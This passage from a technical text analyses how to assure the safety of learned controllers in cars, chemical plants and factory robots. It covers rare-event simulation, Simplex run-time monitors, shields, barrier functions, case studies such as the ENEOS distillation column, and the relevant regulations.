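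Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs as well. In importance sampling, the program draws difficult situations more often than they occur in traffic and corrects for this afterwards. If $\rho(x)$ is the true frequency of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ the frequency in the simulation, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{\rho(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

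Suppose one simulated drive in ten million ends in a dangerous failure. Ordinary simulation would need a billion drives to produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 10 per cent. If the program instead chooses situations so that one drive in ten fails, and each of these situations is a million times rarer in real traffic than in these simulations, 1,000 drives give the same precision.

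Another method, splitting, divides the rare event into stages. The program might first estimate how often the gap falls below 40 metres, then restart many drives from the states where it did and estimate how often the gap falls below 30 metres, and so on. If each of seven stages has a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in ten million, and a thousand runs per stage adds up to only 7,000 runs. The robustness value from falsification can be used to define the stages.

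Both methods can give a low estimate with a small margin of error when they have missed a failure entirely. Importance sampling needs a $q$ that reaches every dangerous situation, and splitting works best if drives get gradually worse before they fail. But a network may fail at an isolated combination of gap and speed, with no warning in neighbouring runs. The estimate also depends on $\rho$, and the frequencies of very rare traffic situations are the hardest to measure. Rare-event simulation is therefore most convincing for a known kind of failure, such as late braking after a cut-in.

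Prior evidence is a different reply. Before testing, engineers already know something from simulations, earlier versions or similar products, and Bayesian statistics lets them count it. In a simple version, they describe their belief about the rate by an exponential distribution that is worth $b$ failure-free hours. After $n$ more hours without a failure, the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below

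$$\frac{3}{b+n}$$

If the prior evidence counts as 20 million hours, the test needs only 10 million more. The formula is sound, but the developers have to justify the 20 million. Hours from an earlier network may not apply after retraining, and the value of simulated hours depends on how accurate the simulator is. If sceptical assessors accept only 1 million, the test still needs 29 million. Prior evidence can shorten a test considerably when it comes from the same frozen controller in similar traffic, but those hours could almost have been counted as test hours.

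Engineers can also combine proofs with tests. If proofs cover the conditions in which the car spends 99 per cent of its time, tests can concentrate on the other 1 per cent, where a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would meet the overall target of one in ten million. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours of testing in those conditions, instead of 30 million hours in ordinary traffic. But this calculation holds only if the proofs' assumptions never fail. If one fails unnoticed once in a million hours, and one in ten of those cases is dangerous, this alone causes one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is all the target allows.

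## Run-time monitoring and a fallback controller

A search can miss failures, and a proof holds only while its assumptions do, so engineers may also want protection while the system is running. A run-time monitor checks the system, and a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over when the monitor detects that continuing would be too dangerous. If both work, even a very bad command from the network need not cause an accident. The analyst can then base much of the safety case on two small components that people can read.

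### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call the combination of an untrusted controller, a monitor and a fallback controller the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, write that its original purpose was to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. With a learned controller, each control step goes as follows:

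1. The sensors measure the state, and the learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still recover from that state, the actuators carry out the proposed command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over until the system is well inside the safe region again.

The test in step 3 depends on what the fallback controller can do. For example, Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to balance a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. Their fallback controller was a proportional controller with four gains. They calculated a region from which this controller should always bring the pole back upright:

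$$x^{\top} P x < 1$$

Here $x$ contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix $P$ sets the shape of the region. An optimisation program computed $P$ to make the region as large as possible without including states from which the fallback controller would fail. The monitor calculates this number every 2 milliseconds, and each calculation takes less than half a microsecond. Developers could replace the network without changing the rule, because the rule does not refer to the network.

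### The last moment to switch

A monitor that waits for a dangerous state to occur is usually too late. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a lead car at 20 m/s. The fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², and its braking takes effect 0.5 seconds after the switch. If the lead car holds its speed, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 13 \text{ metres}$$

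If the lead car instead brakes equally hard to a stop, the ego car has to stop too, and the needed gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 57 \text{ metres}$$

The ego car and its fallback controller are the same in both cases, so the guarantee depends on what is assumed about the lead car. The MathWorks safe distance of 52 metres would be ample under the first assumption but 5 metres short of the 57 needed under the second. If the lead car hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost instantly, the ego car would need 90 metres.

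The distance also depends on whether the learned controller is accelerating the car when the monitor switches. If the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the distance increases from 57 metres to 62.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends models that leave the behaviour of other road users open, since nobody knows exactly when the car in front will brake. A proof then covers every behaviour the model allows, but an engineer still has to set the limits. Platzer's group has built a tool that turns such a proof into a run-time monitor, which checks whether the real system behaves as the model predicts. This monitor could detect a lead car braking at 8 m/s² when the limit in the proof was 6 m/s², but that might be too late to avoid a collision, because the ego car would have needed a gap of 65 metres.

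### Blocking or adjusting single commands

Engineers can also correct the learned controller's commands one at a time instead of handing over control. A shield does this for a controller that chooses from a finite list of commands. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program can compute a shield from a safety requirement and a model of the surroundings. The program treats driving as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It first marks the states that violate the requirement. It then marks any state where every available command could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks only the commands that could lead to a marked state.

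Suppose a cruise control chooses a whole-number acceleration from −3 to 2 m/s² once a second, and an emergency brake can then decelerate the car at 6 m/s² without delay. The ego car is travelling at 30 m/s, 70 metres behind a lead car travelling at 20 m/s. In the worst case, the lead car immediately brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33.3 metres, which leaves the ego car 103.3 metres to stop. The ego car needs 105 metres if it holds its speed for one more second, but only 99.6 metres if it slows by 1 m/s² during that second. The shield therefore blocks 0, 1 and 2 m/s² and allows the three braking commands. A pre-shield offers the policy only those three commands. A post-shield lets the policy choose any command and replaces it if it is blocked.

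If every command carries some risk, engineers can use a probabilistic shield, like those Rieder and colleagues explained with decision trees. Shields need a lot of memory when there are many states. A program can instead analyse only the coming steps during operation, but Könighofer and colleagues note that their method for doing this has no guaranteed limit on its computing time. It suits systems that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a moving car.

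A control barrier function does a similar job for commands on a continuous range. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter picks the command $u$ closest to the learned controller's command that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there as long as some available command satisfies the inequality.

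For the cruise control, $h$ can be the gap minus the MathWorks safe distance. With the ego car's speed $v$, the lead car's speed $v_l$ and the acceleration $u$, the inequality becomes

$$u \le \frac{\alpha h + v_l - v}{1.4}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second and the cars again at 30 and 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 82 m | 30 m | 3.6 m/s² |
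| 72 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 62 m | 10 m | −3.6 m/s² |
| 52 m | 0 m | −7.1 m/s² |

At 72 metres, the filter reduces a commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² to zero but does not change gentle braking. At 52 metres, it requires more braking than the car's maximum of 6 m/s², so no available command satisfies the inequality. A car that had used the filter from further back would have slowed down earlier, but another vehicle cutting in can create this state immediately.

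In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list this among the weaknesses of barrier functions. They add that finding a valid $h$ for a nonlinear system with limited commands is still an open problem, and that small fluctuations near the edge can switch the correction on and off rapidly. One of Song and colleagues' hybrids averaged the two controllers' commands, which avoids abrupt changes, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out.

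Abrupt switching can also keep a system from completing its task. In an experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot spilled the contents of a bag when it ran without a filter. A filter that switched to a safety policy at the last moment prevented the spill, but also kept the robot from lifting the bag.

### Mosaic: a monitor built from simulated runs

All these methods need a model of the plant. Xie and colleagues' framework Mosaic estimates one from simulations of the complete system, including the learned controller. The result is an abstract Markov model, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. In this model, the next state depends only on the present state and command.

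Xie and colleagues simulated each system 20,000 times with random inputs and recorded the states, the commands and the robustness values. They condensed the measurements to three numbers and divided the range of each into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 boxes. Each box became a state of the model, and they rounded the commands to whole numbers. The probability of moving from box $s$ to box $s'$ after command $a$ is the share of recorded cases in which this happened:

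$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

For example, if the car was in a certain box 200 times when the controller commanded −1 m/s², and it moved to a particular neighbouring box in 30 of those cases, the probability of that move is 15 per cent.

A box counts as unsafe if any recorded state in it violated the requirement or came close to doing so. When the robustness values within a box varied too much, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to separate its safe states from its unsafe ones. The models had between 323 and 1,507 states. In new simulations, their safe and unsafe labels were correct 83 to 91 per cent of the time for cruise control, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time for engine fuel control and a chemical reactor.

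Every five simulated seconds, the monitor uses the model to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is above 80 per cent. If it is, a conventional controller takes over. Otherwise, the learned controller stays active.

Xie and colleagues tested nine learned controllers on 100 random inputs each. The safety score is the share of time steps that met a safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance. The performance score is the share that met a performance requirement, such as holding the set speed. The controllers labelled DNN learned by imitation, and the others by reinforcement learning.

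| Learned controller | Safety alone | Safety with monitor | Performance alone | Performance with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.961 |
| Cruise control, DNN1 | 0.511 | 0.975 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| Cruise control, DNN2 | 0.531 | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.692 |
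| Fuel control, DNN1 | 0.845 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.666 |
| Fuel control, DNN2 | 0.786 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.604 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |

Monitoring improved safety most for the cruise control DNN1, whose safety score rose from 0.51 to 0.98 while its performance fell from 0.91 to 0.64. But the conventional cruise control scored almost the same when it ran alone, with 0.974 for safety and 0.648 for performance. The fallback controller was probably driving most of the time, in which case the developers could have left out the network. The results for SAC and TD3 are better evidence for monitoring, because both became safer without losing performance and both performed far better than the conventional controller.

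In fuel control, adding the monitor lowered DNN1's safety score from 0.84 to 0.76, because the conventional fallback controller scored only 0.72 by itself. With DNN2, the monitored system scored 0.70, lower than either of its controllers alone. Developers should therefore test the fallback controller on its own before adding a monitor, and then test the combination.

The query's settings are also lenient. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 50 metres between queries. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the MathWorks example, each query covers only the next second and leaves the following four seconds unchecked. The monitor also does nothing when the estimated probability of a violation is 70 per cent. Even with a score of 0.975, the car was too close for an average of 1.2 seconds in each 50-second drive.

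The safety query took about 0.1 seconds on average, while an average simulation took 36 seconds. The query's share of the simulation time ranged from 0.06 to 3 per cent. Xie and colleagues call this overhead negligible, but they do not report the longest delay, which matters more than the average for a monitor in a real car.

Mosaic also uses the abstract model for falsification. If the model predicts that an input may lead to an unsafe state, Mosaic searches for violations near that input. Xie and colleagues report that Mosaic did best on 13 of 16 problems. For one requirement on the cruise control DNN1, it found violations in 14 of 30 trials, while the Breach toolbox found none and a version of Mosaic with random starting inputs found them in 10. However, three of Mosaic's results repeat the times and simulation counts printed for the random version on other problems. This looks like a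 copying error, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

### Monitors on real machines

Nesti and colleagues tested their arrangement on a real pendulum. When they pushed it hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which brought it back. They also built a small rover that drove along a corridor, controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning. Its monitor reduced the permitted speed in two stages as obstacles came closer and stopped the rover when an obstacle was in the closest zone. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

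Jäger and colleagues measured how much a monitor's look-ahead matters. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path, and they deliberately reversed its steering to make the main controller fail. Looking one control step ahead was enough in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres, but it was not enough on the real robot. The table totals their results for three paths and three arrangements of fallback controllers.

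| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The calculated region left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. A longer look-ahead compensated for them, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, 70 interventions without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent per intervention.

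They then used a neural network trained on a person's steering as the main controller. In three runs on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The network needed about one brief intervention per run, so the runs show that the arrangement can work on a real machine but give little evidence of how often it would fail. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

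Simplex can also protect a machine that is still learning, as *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) demonstrates on a four-legged robot.

### How the protection fails

#### Wrong measurements

A monitor that uses the same radar as the learned controller will also miss the shrinking gap if the radar freezes, as in the earlier FMEA example, however good its switching rule is. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by using only lidar for the rover's monitor, because lidar measures distance directly and its data need no learned processing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and favours different sensors or algorithms over copies of the same one, because copies can share a design fault.

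Some important quantities may have no sensor. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check a property that depends on hidden physical conditions. Road grip is an example. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars to 3 m/s², the switching distance in the earlier example grows from 57 metres to 98. A monitor still set for 6 m/s² would switch 41 metres too late.

#### Late and false alarms

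In the same example with a dry road, every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 3 metres to the needed gap. The network's output may also be late. On the pendulum, the slowest output took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds, so the monitor also checked whether a new output had arrived.

Switching earlier reduces late alarms but produces more false ones. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) quantifies this trade-off for a drone. The penalty is 1 point for leaving the permitted area and $\alpha$ points for any takeover, necessary or not. At the last chance to intervene, taking over is worthwhile when the probability of leaving exceeds $\alpha$. By this rule, Mosaic's threshold of 80 per cent would imply that a takeover is four fifths as bad as a violation, which few people would accept for a car.

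Lazarus and colleagues trained the monitor itself with reinforcement learning, and report that it did better than a hand-designed one in simulation. They restricted the monitor to a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as speed, wind and distance to the boundary, because a neural network would have been too hard to verify. People can read such a rule, but an analyst still has to check that the learned weights are suitable.

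#### Repeated switching

If the monitor returns control as soon as the gap is long enough, the learned controller may shorten the gap again. The car would then brake and accelerate repeatedly, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. Engineers therefore usually set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. On the pendulum, the fallback controller took over when $x^{\top} P x$ reached 1 and returned control only when that value fell below 0.1.

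This does not stop a learned controller from repeating the same mistake. A cruise control that settles at a gap of 50 metres would keep triggering a monitor that requires 57. Developers can limit the number of interventions per drive and leave the fallback controller in control once that limit is reached.

Switching among several fallback controllers needs checking too. Jäger and colleagues used a slow fallback controller that could recover from more states and a fast one that recovered sooner. With a look-ahead of 10 steps, all three violations occurred when the two were combined, although each had kept within the limit when used alone.

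#### No safe state

The rover could stop and wait for a person to acknowledge the alarm. In Lazarus and colleagues' example, a drone with six rotors switches off its motors and opens a parachute. It can do this only once per flight, so a false alarm ends the mission, and the drone may come down on a road. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit by a lorry from behind, so its fallback controller has to keep driving until it reaches a better place to stop. This requires working sensors and a controller that can do far more than brake, which makes the controller harder to verify.

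### What the analyst still needs to know about the network

Zheng and colleagues describe the benefit of Simplex as separating capability from authority. However capable the learned controller is, its commands reach the plant only while the monitor's conditions hold. An analyst can therefore argue that the car will not hit the one in front without knowing why the network chose a particular acceleration. The argument has to cover the sensors, the monitor, the fallback controller, the timing and the assumptions about traffic, and show that a fault in the network's software can't disable the monitor. For this reason, Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the monitor in isolated parts of the same computer.

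The argument may still contain assumptions about the network. The rover's side zones, for example, were kept too narrow for its top speed of 3 m/s, because wider ones would have caused constant false alarms in a 2-metre-wide corridor. Nesti and colleagues considered them sufficient partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. If developers later installed a network that could command higher speeds, they would have to check the zones again.

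Each hazard needs its own rule in the monitor, just as it needs its own formula in falsification. A rule about the gap ahead can conflict with a rule against braking hard in front of a lorry when the car has another vehicle close ahead and the lorry close behind.

As with the separate emergency brake discussed earlier, the analyst needs to know how often the network will trigger the fallback controller. If one intervention in 1,000 ends in a collision, a limit of one collision in ten million hours allows at most one intervention in 10,000 hours. Engineers can find the actual intervention rate only by testing the learned controller in realistic traffic, and they have to measure it again after retraining.

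## Learned controllers in manufacturing

Chemical plants had monitors and fallbacks long before they had learned controllers. The ordinary control system keeps the process at its targets, and a separate protection system shuts it down if a measurement passes a fixed limit. Factories also run much the same process every day, and fences and locked gates keep people away from dangerous machines. An analyst can therefore describe the operating domain of a factory controller far more completely than that of a cruise control.

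### Trips and interlocks

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids with different boiling points. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and the substance with the lower boiling point rises as vapour and leaves at the top. The controller adjusts valves to keep the liquid level and the temperature steady. If it heats the column too much, the pressure may burst the vessel. If it lets the level rise too far, liquid may enter pipes meant for vapour.

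The protection system has its own sensors, computer and valves. When the pressure passes the limit, these valves cut off the steam and the feed, whatever the controller commands. Engineers call this a trip. They also use interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep a robot from starting while the gate in its fence is open.

As with a run-time monitor, the safety argument doesn't depend on why the learned controller opened a valve. The analyst has to show that the trip works, that it acts in time and that the plant is safe afterwards. Safety after the trip is much easier to show for a column than for a car on a motorway, because a column without heat or feed usually settles into a harmless state. The analyst also has to know how often the controller will cause a trip, as with the car's emergency brake.

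### How the separation fails

If a learned controller and its safety trip share a sensor, one sensor fault can make both fail. Suppose a level sensor sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years, the controller then keeps filling the column, and the trip fails on one demand in 100. With separate sensors, the column overfills from this cause about once in 5,000 years. With a shared sensor, it overfills once in 50 years, because neither the controller nor the trip detects the rising level.

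A controller can also wear down the protection by running the plant close to its limits. If the level varies randomly around its average with a normal distribution, the number of times a year that it rises through the trip limit is

$$\nu = \nu_0\,e^{-k^2/2}$$

Here $\nu_0$ is the number of times a year that the level rises through its average, and $k$ is the distance from the average to the limit in standard deviations. If the level rises through its average six times an hour and the limit is five standard deviations away, the plant trips about once in five years. At four standard deviations, it trips 18 times a year. Real disturbances don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the effect is similar. A reward for saving energy can favour raising the average level if the column uses less energy at a higher level. Frequent trips reduce production, which gives managers a reason to raise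 the limit or bypass the trip.

When robots work beside people, no fence separates them. The robot has to detect a person and slow down or stop within a fraction of a second, so the components that do this replace the fence as the protection system.

### The ENEOS distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used reinforcement learning since 2022 to control a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. PID loops and advanced process control, which uses a model to set the loops' targets, already ran much of the process. But they had not worked for two valves that affect both the liquid level and how much waste heat the column can use instead of steam. Operators adjusted these valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical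 plant*.

Yokogawa, which supplies the plant's control system, also provided the learned controller. All of the controller's exploration took place in a simulator. Engineers built a model of the plant from its design information and trained the controller on it (Yokogawa, 2022). They then checked the controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Control Global reports that they went back to training if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.

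For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposals and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. The controller operated the valves itself only after those six months. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

The first test of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller then ran for nearly another year, and in March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years.

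All the published results are the companies' own claims. Control Global's article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's user conference. The table lists the main claims and what an analyst would still want to know.

| Company claim | Remaining question |
|---|---|
| No manual takeover and no substandard product in 35 days | How close did the level come to its alarm and trip limits? |
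| 40 per cent less steam | How would a well-designed model predictive controller have done? The comparison is with manual control. |
| Stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C | Did the feedstock also vary as much as it ever will? |
| More than four years without model-related problems | What counted as a problem, and which versions were running? |

The accounts of which version was in use are hard to reconcile. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started operating in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both may be true if they refer to different modifications. Either way, the 35-day test is evidence only about the old version.

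Even if the claims are correct, they support only a modest bound on the failure rate. By the $3/n$ rule, 840 hours without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur less than once in 280 hours. If the versions were similar enough to count together, four years without a failure lower this bound to about once in 16 months. That rate would be far too high for a controller with no other protection, but it can be acceptable when an independent trip prevents nearly all the resulting accidents. The six months of manual entry don't count towards these hours, because operators could reject a bad setting before it reached the plant.

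During the 35 days, the controller moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. The plant's staff tell this as a story about growing trust. For an analyst, it shows that operators may hesitate to use the off switch, which they should be able to use without asking anyone.

The staff also describe the fallback as normal operation with the plant's control system. Under that system, operators often had to adjust these two valves by hand. After four years of automatic control, they may have lost some of that skill, so the plant would need to let them practise.

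### Robots learning for a production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory test in which a two-armed robot inserted power cables into electric motors and soldered them. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker, and ran the test on the company's production line. The holes were only 0.3 to 0.6 mm wider than the cable tips, and the holes and cables varied from motor to motor.

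The researchers first tried reinforcement learning on the real robot. Exploration repeatedly damaged the soldering iron and the cable tips, the policy often converged to a poor solution, and people had to intervene frequently. The researchers gave up random exploration and trained the controllers by imitation. A person guided the robot through 180 cable insertions. When the trained policy failed, a person demonstrated how to recover, which added five demonstrations for insertion and 14 for soldering.

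The learned controllers also had little control over the robot. An ordinary program set the order of the tasks, and the robot replayed fixed motions wherever possible. During insertion and soldering, the networks could shift the tool but not rotate it. When a force sensor under the motor detected that a cable was stuck, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again.

In just over five hours, the robot completed 108 motors, and 322 of the 324 cable connections were good. Both failures happened when a cable snapped into its hole and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, so the network signaled success and the program moved on before the cable slipped partly out. Kim and colleagues later required the success signal to last for half a second.

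They also compared their learned controllers with alternatives over 150 attempts per task. Theirs succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, more often than conventional camera-guided control. But on cable insertion, conventional control did better than two other learned controllers given the same amount of data, one of them a large pretrained vision-language-action model. The advantage came from giving the network a cropped view of the target hole, which took engineering work.

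#### When the safety monitor is also a network

The robot had no fence, and a neural network used laser scans to detect people and objects ten times a second. The robot stopped if anything entered its workspace, and slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed if anything came within 0.3 to 0.6 metres of the table.

Kim and colleagues also give the usual formula for the distance at which a robot must begin to stop:

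$$S = (v_h + v_r)\,t_r + v_h\,t_s + b + m$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot moves at $v_r$. The system takes $t_r$ to react and $t_s$ to stop, and the robot travels a braking distance $b$ while stopping. The margin $m$ allows for a reaching hand and for errors in the measured positions. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to stop. With a braking distance of 5 centimetres and a margin of 15 centimetres, $S$ is 0.73 metres. A slow-down zone 0.3 metres wide gives much less warning, because the same person crosses it in two cycles of the monitor.

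The safety argument therefore relies heavily on collisions being gentle. At the reduced speed, the robot's arm carries at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limit of 0.49 joules for a hand but above the limit of 0.11 joules for a face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the arm stays below head height, and calculate that slowing to 43 per cent of normal speed would satisfy that limit too. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the same motion at full speed would carry about 0.60 joules, which is above the limit for a hand. If the network fails to detect someone reaching in, the arm stays at full speed, and the robot's built-in collision stop has to limit the injury.

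The network learned from simulated scenes in which moving boxes stood in for people, and from less than eight minutes of real scans without anyone present. Kim and colleagues measured a 9 per cent loss of production time with the monitor, compared with 23 per cent with a simple distance rule. How often the monitor misses a person matters more for safety, and five hours without an injury provide almost no evidence about that. The researchers describe the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

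#### Keeping exploration gentle

Reinforcement learning on a real robot is possible with tighter limits. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm in a laboratory to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Fixed programs handled the approach, and the policy controlled only two directions of movement and one rotation. An operator could take over at any time by holding a button.

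The robot also reduced its own force limit when it touched something:

$$F_{\text{limit}} = \left(\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-F/\theta}\right)F_{\max}$$

Here $F$ is the measured contact force and $F_{\max}$ is 30 newtons. Stranghöner and colleagues chose the constants so that the limit settles at 5 newtons during contact. With $\alpha_{\min} = 0$ and $\theta = 2.8$ newtons, the formula also balances at 5 newtons, but in the simplified model of a rigid contact the limit would jump between 30 newtons and almost zero. With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.15$ and $\theta = 1.27$ newtons, it settles within a few steps. Even then, the force at first contact can reach 30 newtons, because the limit falls only after the sensor has measured a force. An analyst should therefore check whether the part and the tool can withstand 30 newtons.

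Some companies report more ambitious learning on production lines. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) repeats a Chinese robot maker's claim that its robots learned new skills within tens of minutes on a pilot line and then completed every task. The article doesn't explain how the company confined the exploration, so it can't support a safety case. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a slower method used at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. Engineers repeatedly retrained a packaging robot on recordings from the site, including targeted recoveries, as the dataset grew to about ten hours. This avoids random exploration, but each round produces a new controller that needs new tests.

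### What the rules ask

#### Government guidance on industrial AI

In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other government bodies published voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

The guidance is firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It doesn't rule out other kinds of AI, but warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without human involvement, because problems can escalate before anyone notices, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The ENEOS controller has rule-based limits and a way back to manual operation, but nobody approves each command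 any more, which an operator following the guidance would have to justify.

In this guidance, drift means that a model becomes less accurate as new data depart from its training data, for instance after a change to the production process. Even a frozen controller can drift because the plant changes, as when deposits build up in a heat exchanger. The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds and updating models with new data. Updating reduces drift but, like any retraining, weakens the evidence gathered before the update.

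The agencies recommend interpretable models where possible, because opaque ones make it harder to diagnose errors and pass audits. They do not settle whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. They also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers robots and other machines with driven moving parts, but generally does not cover a distillation column itself. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that machinery also includes software that acts as a safety component.

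The regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that a safety function relies on. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change safety limits in a way that creates danger, even during a learning phase. The regulation doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that developers freeze before sale. A manufacturer of a neural safety monitor like Neuromeka's would therefore be wise to plan for an independent assessment. The manufacturer of a learned motion controller with a separate conventional safety system has a better case for avoiding one.

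The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex for products that remain mainly under their own sector's law. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, and manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under the act.

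Machinery law still has to provide an equivalent level of protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the final text, expected that manufacturers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Where no such standards exist yet, manufacturers still have to assess the risks against the current state of the art.

#### ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete application, including tools, workpieces and surroundings. The 2025 edition sets out the requirements for safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier technical specification on robots working beside people. Kim and colleagues took their distance formula from that specification.

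The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because even a low-force arm is dangerous when it holds a soldering iron. Safety functions such as the protective stop and speed limit must be reliable regardless of which system plans the robot's motions. A manufacturer can therefore use a learned policy for the motions and conventional, certified components for the safety functions. If a neural network detects people and triggers the stop, it must meet the same reliability requirement.

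### Accepting a controller for one loop

Suppose a plant wants a frozen learned controller to operate the steam valve that affects the level at the bottom of a column. Operators currently adjust it by hand. If the level leaves the range from 30 to 70 per cent, a conventional controller takes over, which wastes steam but holds the level. At 85 per cent, an independent trip closes the feed. An assessor could ask for the following evidence:

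| Evidence required | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller | The conventional controller does the job as well |
| Drawings and tests of the trip | The trip shares a sensor, computer or valve with the controller |
| Simulator results compared with plant records, including disturbances | The simulator is wrong about how fast the level rises |
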